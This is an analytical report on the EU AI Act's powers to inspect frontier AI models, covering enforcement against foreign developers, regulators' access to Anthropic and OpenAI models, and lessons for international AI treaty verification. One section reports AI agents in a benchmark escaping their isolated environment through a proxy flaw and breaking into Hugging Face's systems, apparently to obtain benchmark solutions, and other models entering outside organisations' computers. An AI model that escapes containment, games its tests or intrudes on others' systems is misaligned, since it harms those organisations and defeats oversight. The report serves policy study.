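"A US address does not put a lab outside the EU regulator's reach," the lawyer Elisabetta Righini said in The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. However, the regulator may find it harder to collect money from a developer than to issue a decision against it.

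Inside the EU, the Commission can enforce a fine through national courts under Article 299 TFEU. If a foreign developer has a bank account in Ireland or customers in Germany who owe it money, the Commission can pursue those assets. Outside the EU, it has few options. American courts generally do not enforce other countries' fines, and the model law on foreign judgments that most US states have adopted excludes fines. The Commission cannot easily collect from the developer's EU representative instead, since Article 101 allows fines only against providers. Under Article 54, the representative must also resign if it believes that the provider is breaking the Act.

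Fines may not make a developer comply. Between 2022 and 2024, data protection authorities in Italy, Greece, France and the Netherlands fined Clearview AI, an American face-recognition company, more than €90 million in total. Clearview had no office in the EU and denied that EU law applied to it. When the Dutch authority imposed its fine in 2024, it said the earlier fines had not changed the company's behaviour and that it would examine whether the directors could be personally liable.

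Unlike Clearview, the large AI developers earn a lot of money in Europe, and many have offices there. They probably worry more about losing access to the market than about the fine. A developer that gives away its weights, has no European customers and keeps its money outside Europe could ignore the Commission completely, and an order to withdraw the model would not delete the copies that people have already downloaded. If it hoped to do business in Europe one day, it would still have reason to be careful, because the Commission has five years to collect a fine once it is final, and each attempt to collect restarts the five years.

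A developer might also try to put its assets out of reach by having a small subsidiary market the model. Oxford Law Blogs describes companies that spread development and marketing across several entities to obscure who the provider is. It argues that this has limited effect because the Act's test is who actually controls the work.

Some developers may argue that their own country's law forbids them to answer. Chinese law, for instance, restricts handing data stored in China to foreign law enforcement without official approval. In 2024 the Commission inspected the offices of the European subsidiaries of Nuctech, a Chinese maker of security scanners, in a case about foreign subsidies and asked for emails stored on servers in China. The subsidiaries asked the General Court to suspend the demand, arguing that complying would break Chinese law. The court's President refused, and they lost their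 appeal the following year. These were urgent rulings and do not settle the question, but they suggest that a developer can't avoid a request simply by keeping the evidence abroad.

The US government may put pressure on the Commission directly. President Donald Trump threatened the EU with "substantial" tariffs after it fined Google $1 billion in July 2026 under the Digital Markets Act, The Next Web reports. A tariff threat gives a developer no legal defence, and the EU courts would not consider it when reviewing a fine. But the Commission is allowed but not required to impose fines, so it can choose a smaller one or wait. Trump had been threatening tariffs over the EU's technology rules since 2025, so the Google fine is some evidence that such threats do not stop the Commission.

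A dispute over model weights could be harder for the Commission to win than one over a fine. The US government might regard the weights of a leading American model as a matter of national security and forbid the company to share them. The company would then have to break either American or European law, and most companies would probably obey the American government. The Commission could still restrict the model in Europe, but it would not learn what the model can do.

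## Models that are unreleased or released only to a few

The Commission's powers over a model depend on the provider placing it on the EU market. A developer that keeps a new model in-house, or supplies it only to a few American companies, may have few or no obligations to the Commission for that model. Developers sometimes hold a model back because it is unusually good at something dangerous, such as breaking into computers, so the Commission may have no power over the models it has most reason to examine.

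### When a model comes under the Act

Article 2 of the Act excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the EU market, and models that exist solely for scientific research. The definition of a general-purpose model in Article 3 also excludes models that a developer uses for research or prototyping before release.

A model can be on the EU market without a public release, because the Act sets no minimum number of customers. If a developer let only five European banks use a hacking model to search their software for flaws, the model would still be on the EU market.

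A model can also reach the EU indirectly, for example when an American developer sells it to another American company, which builds it into a product and sells the product in the EU. Under the Commission's guidelines of July 2025, the developer has then placed the model on the EU market, unless it had clearly ruled out distribution and use there. If the developer had ruled them out, the company selling the product counts as the model's provider. A developer can therefore keep a restricted model outside the Act with a contract clause, as long as it does not supply European customers itself.

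According to Recital 97 of the Act, the duties do not apply to a model that a company uses only for internal processes, if these are not essential for providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. This clearly exempts a developer whose staff use an unreleased model to summarise meetings. The duties probably do apply if the developer uses the model to screen what customers ask a public chatbot, because the chatbot depends on it. A model that helps to design its own successor is harder to classify, and its developer would probably describe that use as research.

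Once a model is on the market, the guidelines let the Commission examine much more of its history. They treat the model's life cycle as starting with the large initial training run, so the provider's duties also cover what it did before release. This fits the Act, which requires the technical documentation to describe training and testing, most of which happen before anyone outside the company uses the model. The research exclusion may delay the Commission's questions about a marketed model's early tests, but it does not block them permanently.

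The life cycle can include versions that the provider never released, because the Commission counts everything a provider develops from one initial training run as a single model. For example, a developer might sell a version with weak hacking skills, then develop a version from the same initial run that is much better at hacking and keep it for its own staff. On the Commission's interpretation, the second version belongs to a model that is already on the market, so the AI Office could ask about it and perhaps demand access. If the second version came from a new training run, it would be a different model and outside the Act until its release.

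The developer could object that it never supplied the second version to anyone, and the guidelines do not bind the courts. The Commission might also have to send a request for information to find out whether the two versions share a training run.

### Military and national security uses

The Act also excludes AI systems intended for military, defence or national security use, as Cybersecurity360's *EU AI Act* notes. The exclusion applies only to systems that serve no other purpose, so the Act still covers a chatbot sold to both an army and the public.

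This exclusion mentions systems but not models. A developer might build a targeting system for a defence ministry on a model that it also sells to ordinary businesses. The Act would not cover the targeting system, but it would still cover the model, so the AI Office could evaluate the model for risks to the public. It is less clear whether the Act covers a model that a developer trains for one ministry and supplies to nobody else. The Commission would probably not try to oversee such a model, because Article 2 also leaves member states' national security powers unchanged.

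| Model | Whether the Commission's powers reach it |
|---|---|
| On general sale in the EU | Yes |
| Supplied to a few selected companies in the EU | Yes |
| Supplied only outside the EU, under contracts that rule out use in the EU | Probably not |
| Unreleased version from the same training run as a marketed model | Yes, on the Commission's interpretation |
| Unreleased model from a new training run, under test in the laboratory | No, until its release |
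| Model that one defence ministry alone receives | Probably not |

### Access to Mythos and GPT-6 Astra

In spring 2026 European officials could not get access to Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model that was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. LaCasse, in *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*, reports that the AI Office's director, Lucilla Sioli, discussed the problem with a committee of the European Parliament on 6 May. Her office had talked to Anthropic but had not obtained access. Sioli said the office's analysis of the model had shown significant capabilities. Without access, the office presumably based this analysis on what Anthropic and others had published.

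Around the same time, Anthropic declined to meet members of the European Parliament and representatives of ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, to discuss Mythos, reportedly objecting that the invitation had come at short notice. By contrast, George Osborne, a former British finance minister who led OpenAI's side of the discussions, wrote to the Commission to offer access to a new model that could also find and exploit weaknesses. He said that OpenAI wanted to help Europe defend its institutions and utilities. LaCasse's article describes only an offer and continuing talks, although its headline states that OpenAI granted access.

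Responding to Anthropic, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that once the Commission's enforcement powers took effect in August, it would make sure to receive access to Mythos "if needed". Hans de Vries, formerly of ENISA's management board, thought the matter was less urgent, saying that companies were already repairing their software successfully with less sophisticated models.

Anthropic offered ENISA access to Mythos before August, according to Agence Europe, when the Commission could not yet compel it.

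The US government, like Anthropic, was an obstacle. It had sharply restricted the distribution of Mythos outside the United States, as AFP explains in Boursorama's *L'Europe peut-elle vraiment protéger ses citoyens des dérives de l'IA?* An English version, The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*, links the months of delay to US export control orders. An anonymous EU official told AFP that the problem could happen again.

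In June Anthropic released a newer version, Mythos 5, to a limited number of approved partners. On 10 September Regnier announced that ENISA had received access to Mythos 5 and was testing it (The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026)). ENISA got access about three months after the approved partners, according to Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (2026).

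Regnier added that ENISA had already received access to OpenAI's latest models, including GPT-6 Astra. He did not say whether ENISA had tested Astra. The terms of access are not public for either model, so it is unclear whether ENISA could test a version without safeguards.

### What the negotiated access shows about the Commission's powers

ENISA is a separate agency that gives advice and technical support on cybersecurity. The AI Act does not empower it to demand access to a model, and it obtained access to Mythos 5 by agreement. Regnier credited "constructive engagement with Anthropic". The Commission has not announced an access decision for either model, so ENISA's tests are not an example of the Commission using Article 92.

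The difference also affects what the Commission can do with the results. ENISA supports the Commission department that includes the AI Office, so the officials who supervise Anthropic could well see its findings. But if ENISA found that Mythos 5 could shut down a power grid, the AI Office would probably have to run its own evaluation under Article 92 before it could order Anthropic to add safeguards.

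The Commission's powers may have indirectly helped secure access. Anthropic knew in May that the Commission expected to be able to demand access from August, and ENISA got access about five weeks after that date. This is weak evidence of pressure, because both companies had made their offers earlier. OpenAI also had its own reasons to help, since it could present itself as the more cooperative company while Anthropic was being criticized. The American restrictions may also explain the timing better than the Commission's actions do.

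Regnier's claim that the Commission would secure access also went further than the Act supports. Anthropic is subject to the Act for the models it sells in Europe, but Article 92 concerns access to a particular model. If Anthropic supplied Mythos 5 commercially to even one company in the EU, the model was on the EU market. If all its partners were elsewhere and their contracts ruled out European use, the Commission would have had to rely on the life-cycle argument, which would have worked only if Mythos 5 shared a training run with a model on sale in Europe. Giving ENISA free access for testing probably does not itself count as placing the model on the market, because it is not an ordinary commercial supply.

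Voluntary access can also end whenever the developer chooses. Martino Lena points out in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (2026) that Anthropic did not give the UK's AI Security Institute access to Mythos 5.1 before the model's release. A few days later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to letting outside evaluators work inside it. Anthropic may have made both decisions in good faith, but a public body cannot plan its work around such decisions.

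ENISA's experience shows that European officials can sometimes examine a restricted model without a legal dispute. It does not show whether the Commission could have forced Anthropic to provide access over the US government's objections.

### How AI agents got out of their tests

The second test of the Act's limits began on 9 July 2026, when OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures how well models exploit weaknesses in software. The agents were supposed to stay in an isolated environment. According to Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic*, one of them found an unknown flaw in a package cache proxy, a server that stores copies of software. The agents used this flaw to reach the open internet and then broke into Hugging Face's systems, apparently to find the solutions to the benchmark.

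Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 actions by the agents. The intrusion did not affect the other models, datasets and software packages that its customers use. Two OpenAI models had generated more than 700 agents that joined the attack, according to ECO.

Anthropic then reviewed about 141,000 of its own test runs and found that Claude models, including Mythos 5, had entered the systems of three organisations. The models got in through weak passwords and connections that required no login, not through unknown flaws. Anthropic blamed the models' internet access on a misunderstanding with Irregular, the company running the tests with it. Știrile ProTV's *UE a discutat cu OpenAI şi Anthropic după incidentele cibernetice* reports that Anthropic denied Claude had escaped or deliberately tried to escape.

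Anthropic's distinction matters technically, because a model that breaks out of a closed environment is harder to contain than one whose operators left the environment open. It matters less to the three organisations, because the models entered their computers either way. The Commission's argument about the Act also does not depend on the model having escaped on purpose.

Both companies told the Commission about the incidents before the public learned of them, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. On 31 July, two days before the Commission's enforcement powers began, a Commission official said that the companies would provide more information and that the Commission might "follow up more formally".

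### The requests of October and November 2026

On 9 October the Commission called a special meeting of the scientific panel to discuss incidents in which developers had lost control of their models. The panel also discussed models that may become harder to monitor and AI that improves itself, according to the Commission. Virkkunen spoke to the panel about incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and independent organisations that evaluate models (Punto Informatico).

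Five days later, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the hacks. According to Constantin's account of the report, the companies had already supplied documents voluntarily, but the AI Office had judged the documents insufficient and sent requests for information.

Euronews was most likely describing the August letters to the two companies, or follow-ups to them, rather than a separate set of questions about the hacks. On the day of the report, Virkkunen said the AI Office's requests covered security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how people use models, the same subjects as the August letters to about ten developers. In November she distinguished these initial questions from the later, specific ones about incidents.

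ECO reports that on 6 November the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, which of them happened in Europe and which models had behaved in this way. These are sensible questions for a safety regulator, but the answers would also help the Commission determine whether the Act applies.

### Whether the Act covers a model still under test

Some lawyers argue that the Act applies to models on the market but not to those still being tested. A Commission official replied that the Commission would not apply the rules during testing. But the Act would apply if a model left the test environment and affected the EU market, as the official said had happened with Hugging Face (Punto Informatico).

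Regnier later put the Commission's position more strongly, telling AFP that it could enforce the law "starting from the testing phase" if a provider lost control of a model and this affected the EU's internal market.

The wording of Article 2 supports the lawyers. It excludes testing before release and makes no exception for tests that go wrong. A model that breaks into another company's computers during such a test has not been placed on the market either, because its developer has not supplied it to anyone. The official's reply seems to add a condition that is not in the law.

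Article 2's exclusion for testing does not cover tests in real-world conditions, as Hardwareluxx notes. This exception might help the Commission, since an agent that attacks a working website is operating in the real world. However, the Act defines real-world testing as the temporary testing of an AI system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulated environment. OpenAI intended to test its agents inside such an environment, and nobody intended them to attack Hugging Face. The definition also covers systems, not models. The Commission could argue that the exclusion protects tests only while they stay contained, but this argument would rest more on the exclusion's purpose than on its wording.

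The official's phrase about an impact on the EU market resembles the Act's definition of systemic risk, which refers to a significant impact on that market. But this definition determines which dangers a provider must address once the Act applies to its model, not whether the Act applies.

Other parts of the Act support the Commission's position better. Article 55 requires providers to assess and reduce systemic risks that may come from a model's "development", release or use. Under Recital 115, a provider should report a serious incident caused by the development or use of its model. These references to development would be odd if the Act did not cover anything before release.

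Still, the recital cannot override Article 2. In *Nilsson* (1998), the Court of Justice held that the preamble to an EU law has no binding force and cannot justify departing from the law's provisions. Article 55's reference to development is binding, but that article applies only to providers of models the Act covers.

Both parts of the text make sense if the Commission's powers over a model begin when it is released. The Commission must then not intervene while a model is purely experimental, but once the provider releases it, the Commission can ask what happened during development and whether the provider dealt with the risks. This is close to the guidelines' life-cycle approach. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, similarly told AFP that developers must have dealt with safety risks by the time a model reaches the market.

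On this reading, the answer can differ for each model in the incidents. If Anthropic had already released Mythos 5 to a partner in the EU when a test went wrong, the exclusion would not apply, because it covers only testing before release. If the release came after the test, the Commission could still examine the test as part of the model's life cycle. If a model never reached the European market and came from its own training run, the lawyers would probably be right about that model.

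The Commission might be able to ask about the incidents even in that last case. A developer often uses the same security staff and the same kind of isolated environment for all its models. If an unreleased model broke out of its environment, the developer's marketed models might be able to do so too. Information about the incident could then be necessary for checking whether the developer protects the marketed models adequately, and the Commission can request information necessary for that check under Article 91. This reasoning does not justify demanding access to the unreleased model itself.

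Fines would be harder to justify than questions, partly because the Commission's power to impose them began only on 2 August. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, and Anthropic disclosed its incidents on 30 July. Under Article 49 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, authorities may not impose a heavier penalty than the one that applied when the offence took place. The Commission therefore probably could not fine either company for a failure that was over by July. It could fine them for misleading answers in the autumn, or for dangerous weaknesses that they left in place after 2 August.

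The people who made the law also disagree about this. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, and three other members of the Parliament said that the Act does not apply to research, testing or development. They complained that this leaves people and companies in Europe exposed to dangerous experiments. Benifei knows what the negotiators discussed, but courts give little weight to what a legislator says about a law after its adoption. The members also want new legislation, which is easier to argue for if the Act has a gap, while the Commission wants to show that its existing powers are enough.

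If a developer refuses to answer on this ground, the EU courts will have to decide. The Commission is less likely to lose if its request explains how every question relates to a model on sale in Europe.

### Hungary's proposal to put EU experts inside laboratories

In October 2026 the Hungarian government published an informal discussion paper proposing a much more direct approach to testing before release. A Frontier AI Safety Team (FAST) of EU experts would work with developers as they built and tested their models. The experts would assess risks and could intervene if necessary. They might even slow or stop the development of a model they considered too risky, as 444's *Tanács Zoltán* (2026) reports from an interview with Hungary's technology minister, Zoltán Tanács.

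According to Newsbomb's *Politico για Anthropic*, laboratories would be required to have independent evaluators on site. Hungary also wanted the evaluators to undergo security checks in advance, and a network of national contact points for when a provider loses control of a model (Calea Europeană's *UE are nevoie de un plan de intervenție în cazul incidentelor grave*).

Such a team could learn things that no evaluation of a finished model would show. If OpenAI had allowed European experts to watch the ExploitGym test, they might have noticed the agents reaching the internet and asked OpenAI to stop the test. They would also know about tests that the company abandoned or left out of its reports.

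The proposal would almost certainly require a new law. Under the current Act, the Commission cannot inspect a model provider's offices, and the exclusion for testing covers much of the work the team would watch. The Commission can restrict or withdraw a model under Article 93, but it cannot order a developer to stop training one. Hungary cannot start the legislative process, because in this field only the Commission can formally propose an EU law.

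Most of the leading laboratories are also outside the EU. European officials cannot enter an office in San Francisco without permission, but the EU could require developers to admit its experts as a condition of selling a model in Europe. A developer would then have to decide whether access to the European market was worth letting them in. It would worry about its secrets, since the experts would see its plans for future models as well as the models it already sells.

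A power to stop development would need particularly careful rules. If a model escaped its test environment and the experts wanted training to stop, for example, the rules would have to settle how strong the evidence must be, how long the pause lasts and who hears the developer's appeal. The experts could end a project by mistake if the appeal took a year, but the power would be of little use in an emergency if the developer could carry on during the appeal.

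Finland and Estonia have also shown interest in parts of the idea. Before the first meeting of EU leaders devoted to AI, they sent a letter calling for EU-wide measures to respond to serious AI incidents and an independent European capacity to evaluate the most advanced models, Calea Europeană reports. That could mean a stronger AI Office without anyone working permanently inside a company.

Tanács repeated the proposal on 1 December at a meeting of EU ministers in Brussels. Amodei had just published another essay calling for independent outside experts to take part in development and testing. Tanács welcomed the similarity but argued that companies' voluntary promises were not enough and that governments had to take over such initiatives (444). He also called for an international agreement on AI safety. The French and Estonian ministers supported more international cooperation, according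 to UA.News' *EU ministers call for global AI safety pact*. The ministers do not appear to have decided on the Hungarian team.

The Commission's January 2027 workshop on embedded evaluations could produce useful rules for outsiders who work inside a developer, but it would not give the EU a right to place them there.

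## What the EU arrangement shows about inspection between states

If governments agreed to limit the development of advanced AI, each would want to check that the others were complying. Their inspectors might need to examine private companies' models. The EU's arrangement is arguably the closest existing precedent for giving an outside body a legal right to inspect the most advanced models when their developers keep the weights secret.

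This claim concerns only a legal right of access. The Commission does not appear to have used that right yet, so nobody knows how an inspection would go. The claim is also limited to a public authority inspecting companies. The Commission does not inspect other governments, and it did not need the consent of the United States or China, where most leading developers are based.

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024), which predates the Commission's powers, describes an international team visiting AI developers and names the on-site inspections of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) as the closest precedent. The IAEA is a better comparison than the EU arrangement for how states consent to inspection, but a worse one for protecting secrets. An inspector who can read a model's weights may be able to copy them, whereas IAEA inspectors mainly check that nobody has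 diverted nuclear material, which they can't take by measuring it.

### Other inspectors and what they may see

The UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) test frontier models with the developers' consent. In August 2024, CAISI's predecessor signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic covering major new models before and after release. Developers sometimes give these bodies access that customers don't get. In 2025, for example, OpenAI let the UK institute test versions of its ChatGPT agent with some safeguards removed. The detailed secrecy terms are not public, but a US federal official who unlawfully discloses a company's trade secrets commits a crime. Developers can refuse access, and Anthropic did not give the UK institute Mythos 5.1 before its release.

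In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI pledged to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. Anthropic began with METR in October. According to Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, six METR employees have office space, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. They are not allowed to see customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. Anthropic can't veto their findings but can require narrow redactions. METR may dispute these in public but may not reveal the redacted content. Other evaluators have weaker rights. SecureBio, for instance, needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

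OpenAI's version is more restrictive. On 16 November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. They may receive source code, training data and checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months, studying whether models try to undermine their developers' control (Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026)). However, Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) points out that OpenAI may withhold information from Apollo to protect security or intellectual property, and that it chooses which employees Apollo can speak to.

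Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the pilot because OpenAI ran it voluntarily, but argues that it falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive pledged. He quotes Apollo's explanation that it can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. Apollo is allowed to tell readers when OpenAI has declined to confirm something.

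Embedded evaluators have probably seen more of the leading models than the Commission has, including models still in training. But they depend on the company for their next invitation. When METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, investigated the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI first gave them two days on site, then extended this to six over three visits. A more complete set of transcripts arrived only on the last visit, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. The investigators stood by their findings but said that the risk of deterring developers from inviting evaluators after future incidents had influenced how they drafted, edited and redacted the report. An inspector with a legal right of access has much less reason to worry about this, because the company must cooperate next time too.

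The Digital Services Act gives the Commission an older power over online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The Commission can order them to give access to their databases and algorithms, such as the program that ranks posts, and to explain how these work. It must protect professional secrets, but a platform can't refuse access on the grounds of trade secrecy. Independent researchers can also obtain data, but the platform may ask for changes to a request that endangers its security or trade secrets.

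Christoph considers this law the closest precedent for how the AI Office might use its tools. The Commission opened a case against the social network X within months of the rules taking effect. In January 2025 it asked X for internal documents on its recommendation system and access to some of its APIs, and that December it fined X €120 million. Requests for information are now routine. On 2 December 2026, the Commission sent them to Google, Apple and Meta about apps that make fake nude images, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). This record shows the Commission's willingness to investigate large American companies better than anything it has yet done under the AI Act. But it tells us little about whether officials can safely examine a dangerous model, because a ranking algorithm, if stolen, could not be used to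 attack infrastructure such as a power grid.

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, gives inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) access to sites that may hold both commercial and military secrets. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes how they visit declared facilities, take samples and compare states' declarations with trade and facility records. A member state that suspects another of cheating can also request a challenge inspection, a visit at very short notice that the suspected state may not refuse.

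The suspected state can limit what the inspectors see, under a procedure called managed access. It may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment, log off computers, and restrict sample analysis to checking for certain listed chemicals. If it gives less than full access, it must make every reasonable effort to answer the inspectors' concern in another way. For example, in a factory that makes both pesticides and a secret rocket fuel, the owner could cover the fuel line and let the inspectors test the waste water for traces of nerve agent.

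The treaty's Confidentiality Annex requires OPCW staff to sign secrecy agreements that bind them for five years after they leave. It also provides for a commission to settle disputes over leaks, but the OPCW itself is not liable if its staff reveal a secret. By contrast, the EU would have to pay damages for a serious breach if the developer could prove its loss.

| Inspector | Examines frontier models | Can insist on access | Experience so far |
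|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission, AI Act | Yes | Yes | Requests for information only, as far as is known |
| UK and US government institutes | Yes | No | Tests since 2024 |
| Embedded evaluators | Yes, including unreleased ones | No | Since October 2026 |
| European Commission, Digital Services Act | Mainly other algorithms | Yes | Several cases and a fine |
| OPCW | No | Yes | Thousands of routine inspections |

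Only the Commission, under the AI Act, has a general right to insist on access to frontier models. But the Chemical Weapons Convention is the closer precedent for a treaty, because states agreed to let an international body inspect sites on their territory.

### What a treaty could borrow

The EU does not let a company withhold business secrets from the inspector, but it requires the inspector to keep them confidential. A treaty could start from the same rule. Anthropic has accepted a voluntary form of it. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the company can't publish safety information that is commercially sensitive or useful to malicious actors, so it shows the information to evaluators, who publish their evidence and conclusions.

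A treaty would need stronger penalties for leaks than the EU has. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, proposes criminal penalties for verification staff who reveal secrets. These should deter an inspector who wants to sell a secret, but they would do little to deter one who spies for a government, because that government would be unlikely to prosecute its own agent.

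Matching inspectors' access to the question they need to answer would probably carry over best from the EU arrangement to inspection between states. The 2026 Implementing Regulation requires access to be appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* similarly suggests that treaty inspectors could see enough to rule out a forbidden training run but not enough to learn what the computers were working on.

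Suppose a treaty forbids training runs of more than 10^27 operations. A data centre has 100,000 chips, each of which can perform at most 10^15 operations a second, so together they can perform 10^20 a second. They would need 10^7 seconds, or about 116 days, to reach the limit. If sealed meters and job records show that no job ran for more than 30 days, the largest possible run was about 2.6 × 10^26 operations, roughly a quarter of the limit. Inspectors can establish this without seeing weights, source code or training data, but they would still have to check that the developer did not save a half-trained model and continue training it elsewhere.

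Inspectors would need to know much more if the treaty instead forbade models that can help someone make a biological weapon. An electricity meter can't show whether a model has that ability, so they would have to test the model with questions and perhaps fine-tune it to look for hidden abilities. Negotiators could therefore make inspections less intrusive by limiting computing power rather than capabilities, but the limit would miss a small model that turned out to be dangerous.

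The EU's rule on objections to named experts is too weak for a treaty because it puts a heavy burden of proof on the provider. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the OPCW sends each state a list of its inspectors, and the state has 30 days to reject anyone on it without proving anything. Once notified of an inspection, the state can no longer remove anyone from the team. A government can therefore exclude a suspected spy in advance but can't delay an inspection by arguing about who should come. A treaty on AI would do better to copy this procedure.

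A treaty could also punish refusal itself, as the AI Act does with fines that can reach 3% of a company's turnover. It would have to cover refusals by both companies and governments. Each government could pass a law that fines companies for turning inspectors away, as the US law implementing the Chemical Weapons Convention already does for chemical plants. But if a government itself refused, nobody could fine it in this way. The other states could only treat the refusal as a breach and respond with sanctions, or stop keeping their own side of the agreement. This might work against a small country, but it would be dangerous between the United States and China, because ending the agreement could restart the race it was meant to prevent.

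### What depends on the EU's position

The Commission has power over foreign developers because they want to sell in Europe. The AI Act mostly affects non-European companies, as The Next Web notes, and these companies can weigh the burden of an inspection against the revenue they would lose by leaving. Governments in a treaty would instead weigh whether they learned as much about their rival as the rival learned about them. The AI Act offers the United States no such exchange, since it gives American officials no right to inspect the French developer Mistral.

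The EU's courts matter almost as much, because developers can turn to them and the Commission must obey their judgments. Neither the United States nor China accepts the general jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice, so a treaty would need its own tribunal or would have to leave disputes to diplomats. If disputes were left to diplomats, a government that distrusted the inspectors would have little protection except refusing them access.

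Neither of those governments has agreed to the EU's inspections, and Washington has restricted exports of a model and threatened tariffs over the EU's technology rules. Its record on chemical weapons also suggests it would want exceptions. The Chemical Weapons Convention does not let a state refuse a challenge inspection, but the US law that implements it allows the President to refuse any inspection that may threaten national security. The law also forbids inspectors to send samples abroad for analysis. If other states copied the national security exception for AI, inspectors could lose access to the most important data centres, because almost any leading laboratory now matters to national security.

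The AI Act also leaves out most military AI and many unreleased models, which a treaty would have to cover. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the proceedings of a workshop, notes that verification does not normally bring full transparency, because states are reluctant to reveal the full extent of their military capabilities. A treaty that exempted military laboratories would let a government move a forbidden project into one, but covering them would mean inspecting some of the best-guarded computers in the country.

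Spying is the most serious obstacle. A developer that dislikes the AI Office mainly fears a leak or an inconvenient finding, but a government would have to assume that some inspectors worked for a rival's intelligence service. In 1999 US officials acknowledged that American spies had served on the United Nations teams that searched Iraq for forbidden weapons. AI companies have a similar worry even about evaluators they choose themselves. Reuters reports that they discussed having employees watch the embedded teams and barring evaluators from working at two laboratories at once, in case someone took secrets to a competitor. The American and Chinese governments would probably be at least as cautious about each other's engineers.

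### Whether the EU is a good model for a treaty

The history of the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no formal system of verification, is the best reason to take the EU arrangement seriously. States negotiated a verification system during the 1990s, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001, partly because inspections might expose companies' secrets. *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024), a review of international security agreements, notes this concern and argues that the lack of verification allowed states to break the treaty. An AI treaty would face the same objection from companies with even more valuable secrets. Its supporters could now point to an EU law that gives a public authority access to such secrets and sets out in detail what the authority may demand, who may examine it and how long an expert's business ties count against them.

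Much of that detail would be useful even to governments that barely trusted each other. A treaty binds states, so each government would need a domestic law to make its companies cooperate. Scher and Thiergart (2024) point out in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that many methods for checking a treaty could also help a government regulate companies at home. The reverse should also be true. If the AI Office learned how to test a model on the developer's own computers without letting the weights leave, other inspectors could use the same set-up.

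*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes national regulation alongside an international agency whose safeguards would grow gradually. Europe has done something similar with nuclear inspection. The Commission has inspected civil nuclear plants since the late 1950s under the treaty that created Euratom, the European atomic energy community. In the 1970s the IAEA agreed to work with Euratom's inspectors and check their findings, so it could build on an existing system. The AI Office could one day have a role like Euratom's. Christoph adds that regulators elsewhere could build on the EU's work if it produces useful safety information, and that an international network including the EU, the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and South Korea is already developing shared evaluation methods.

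Euratom differs from the AI Act because its members had agreed by treaty to the Commission's inspections. The AI Act shows at most that companies will tolerate some supervision in exchange for access to a large market. It does not show that any state would let foreigners inspect its leading laboratories.

The EU arrangement could mislead negotiators most about secrecy. If Article 78 works, it is because developers can expect EU officials to obey EU law most of the time. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) sets a stricter standard for states. Verification should protect state secrets and personal data as well as corporate secrets, and any unauthorised access counts as a leak, even if nothing becomes public. An inspector's promise can't meet that standard between rivals, so the paper looks for mechanisms that need less trust, such as sensors attached to AI chips to measure how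 much computing the chips do. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) also expects that AI treaties, like nuclear treaties, will have to protect sensitive information against well-resourced adversaries.

Much of this technology isn't ready. Scher and Thiergart argue that more access, such as physical inspections of data centres, can often make up for the missing tools. This is probably true for detecting violations. But the less the technology can do, the more inspectors have to see for themselves, which is what rival governments will be least willing to allow.

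A treaty that copied the EU might also inspect the wrong thing. The AI Office starts with models on the market, which developers cannot completely hide. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* warns that checks on public models would miss large private uses, such as cyberattacks, disinformation operations or unsafe research. To find those, inspectors would have to look for the chips being used. A finished model is easy to hide, but training a frontier model takes a lot of expensive equipment and electricity, as *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* points out in reply to critics who say AI is too intangible to inspect.

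Negotiators should be careful with the chemical weapons precedent too. *Governing dual-use technologies* describes the OPCW's right to carry out challenge inspections as crucial to the treaty's effectiveness, but no state requested one in the treaty's first 28 years. None did so even after OPCW investigators concluded that Syria's air force had used chemical weapons in 2017 and 2018, when Syria was already a party to the treaty. The threat of inspection may have deterred other states, but this is hard to measure. Governments may also fear the consequences of accusing another state directly, in which case an AI treaty should rely more on routine visits, which do not imply an accusation.

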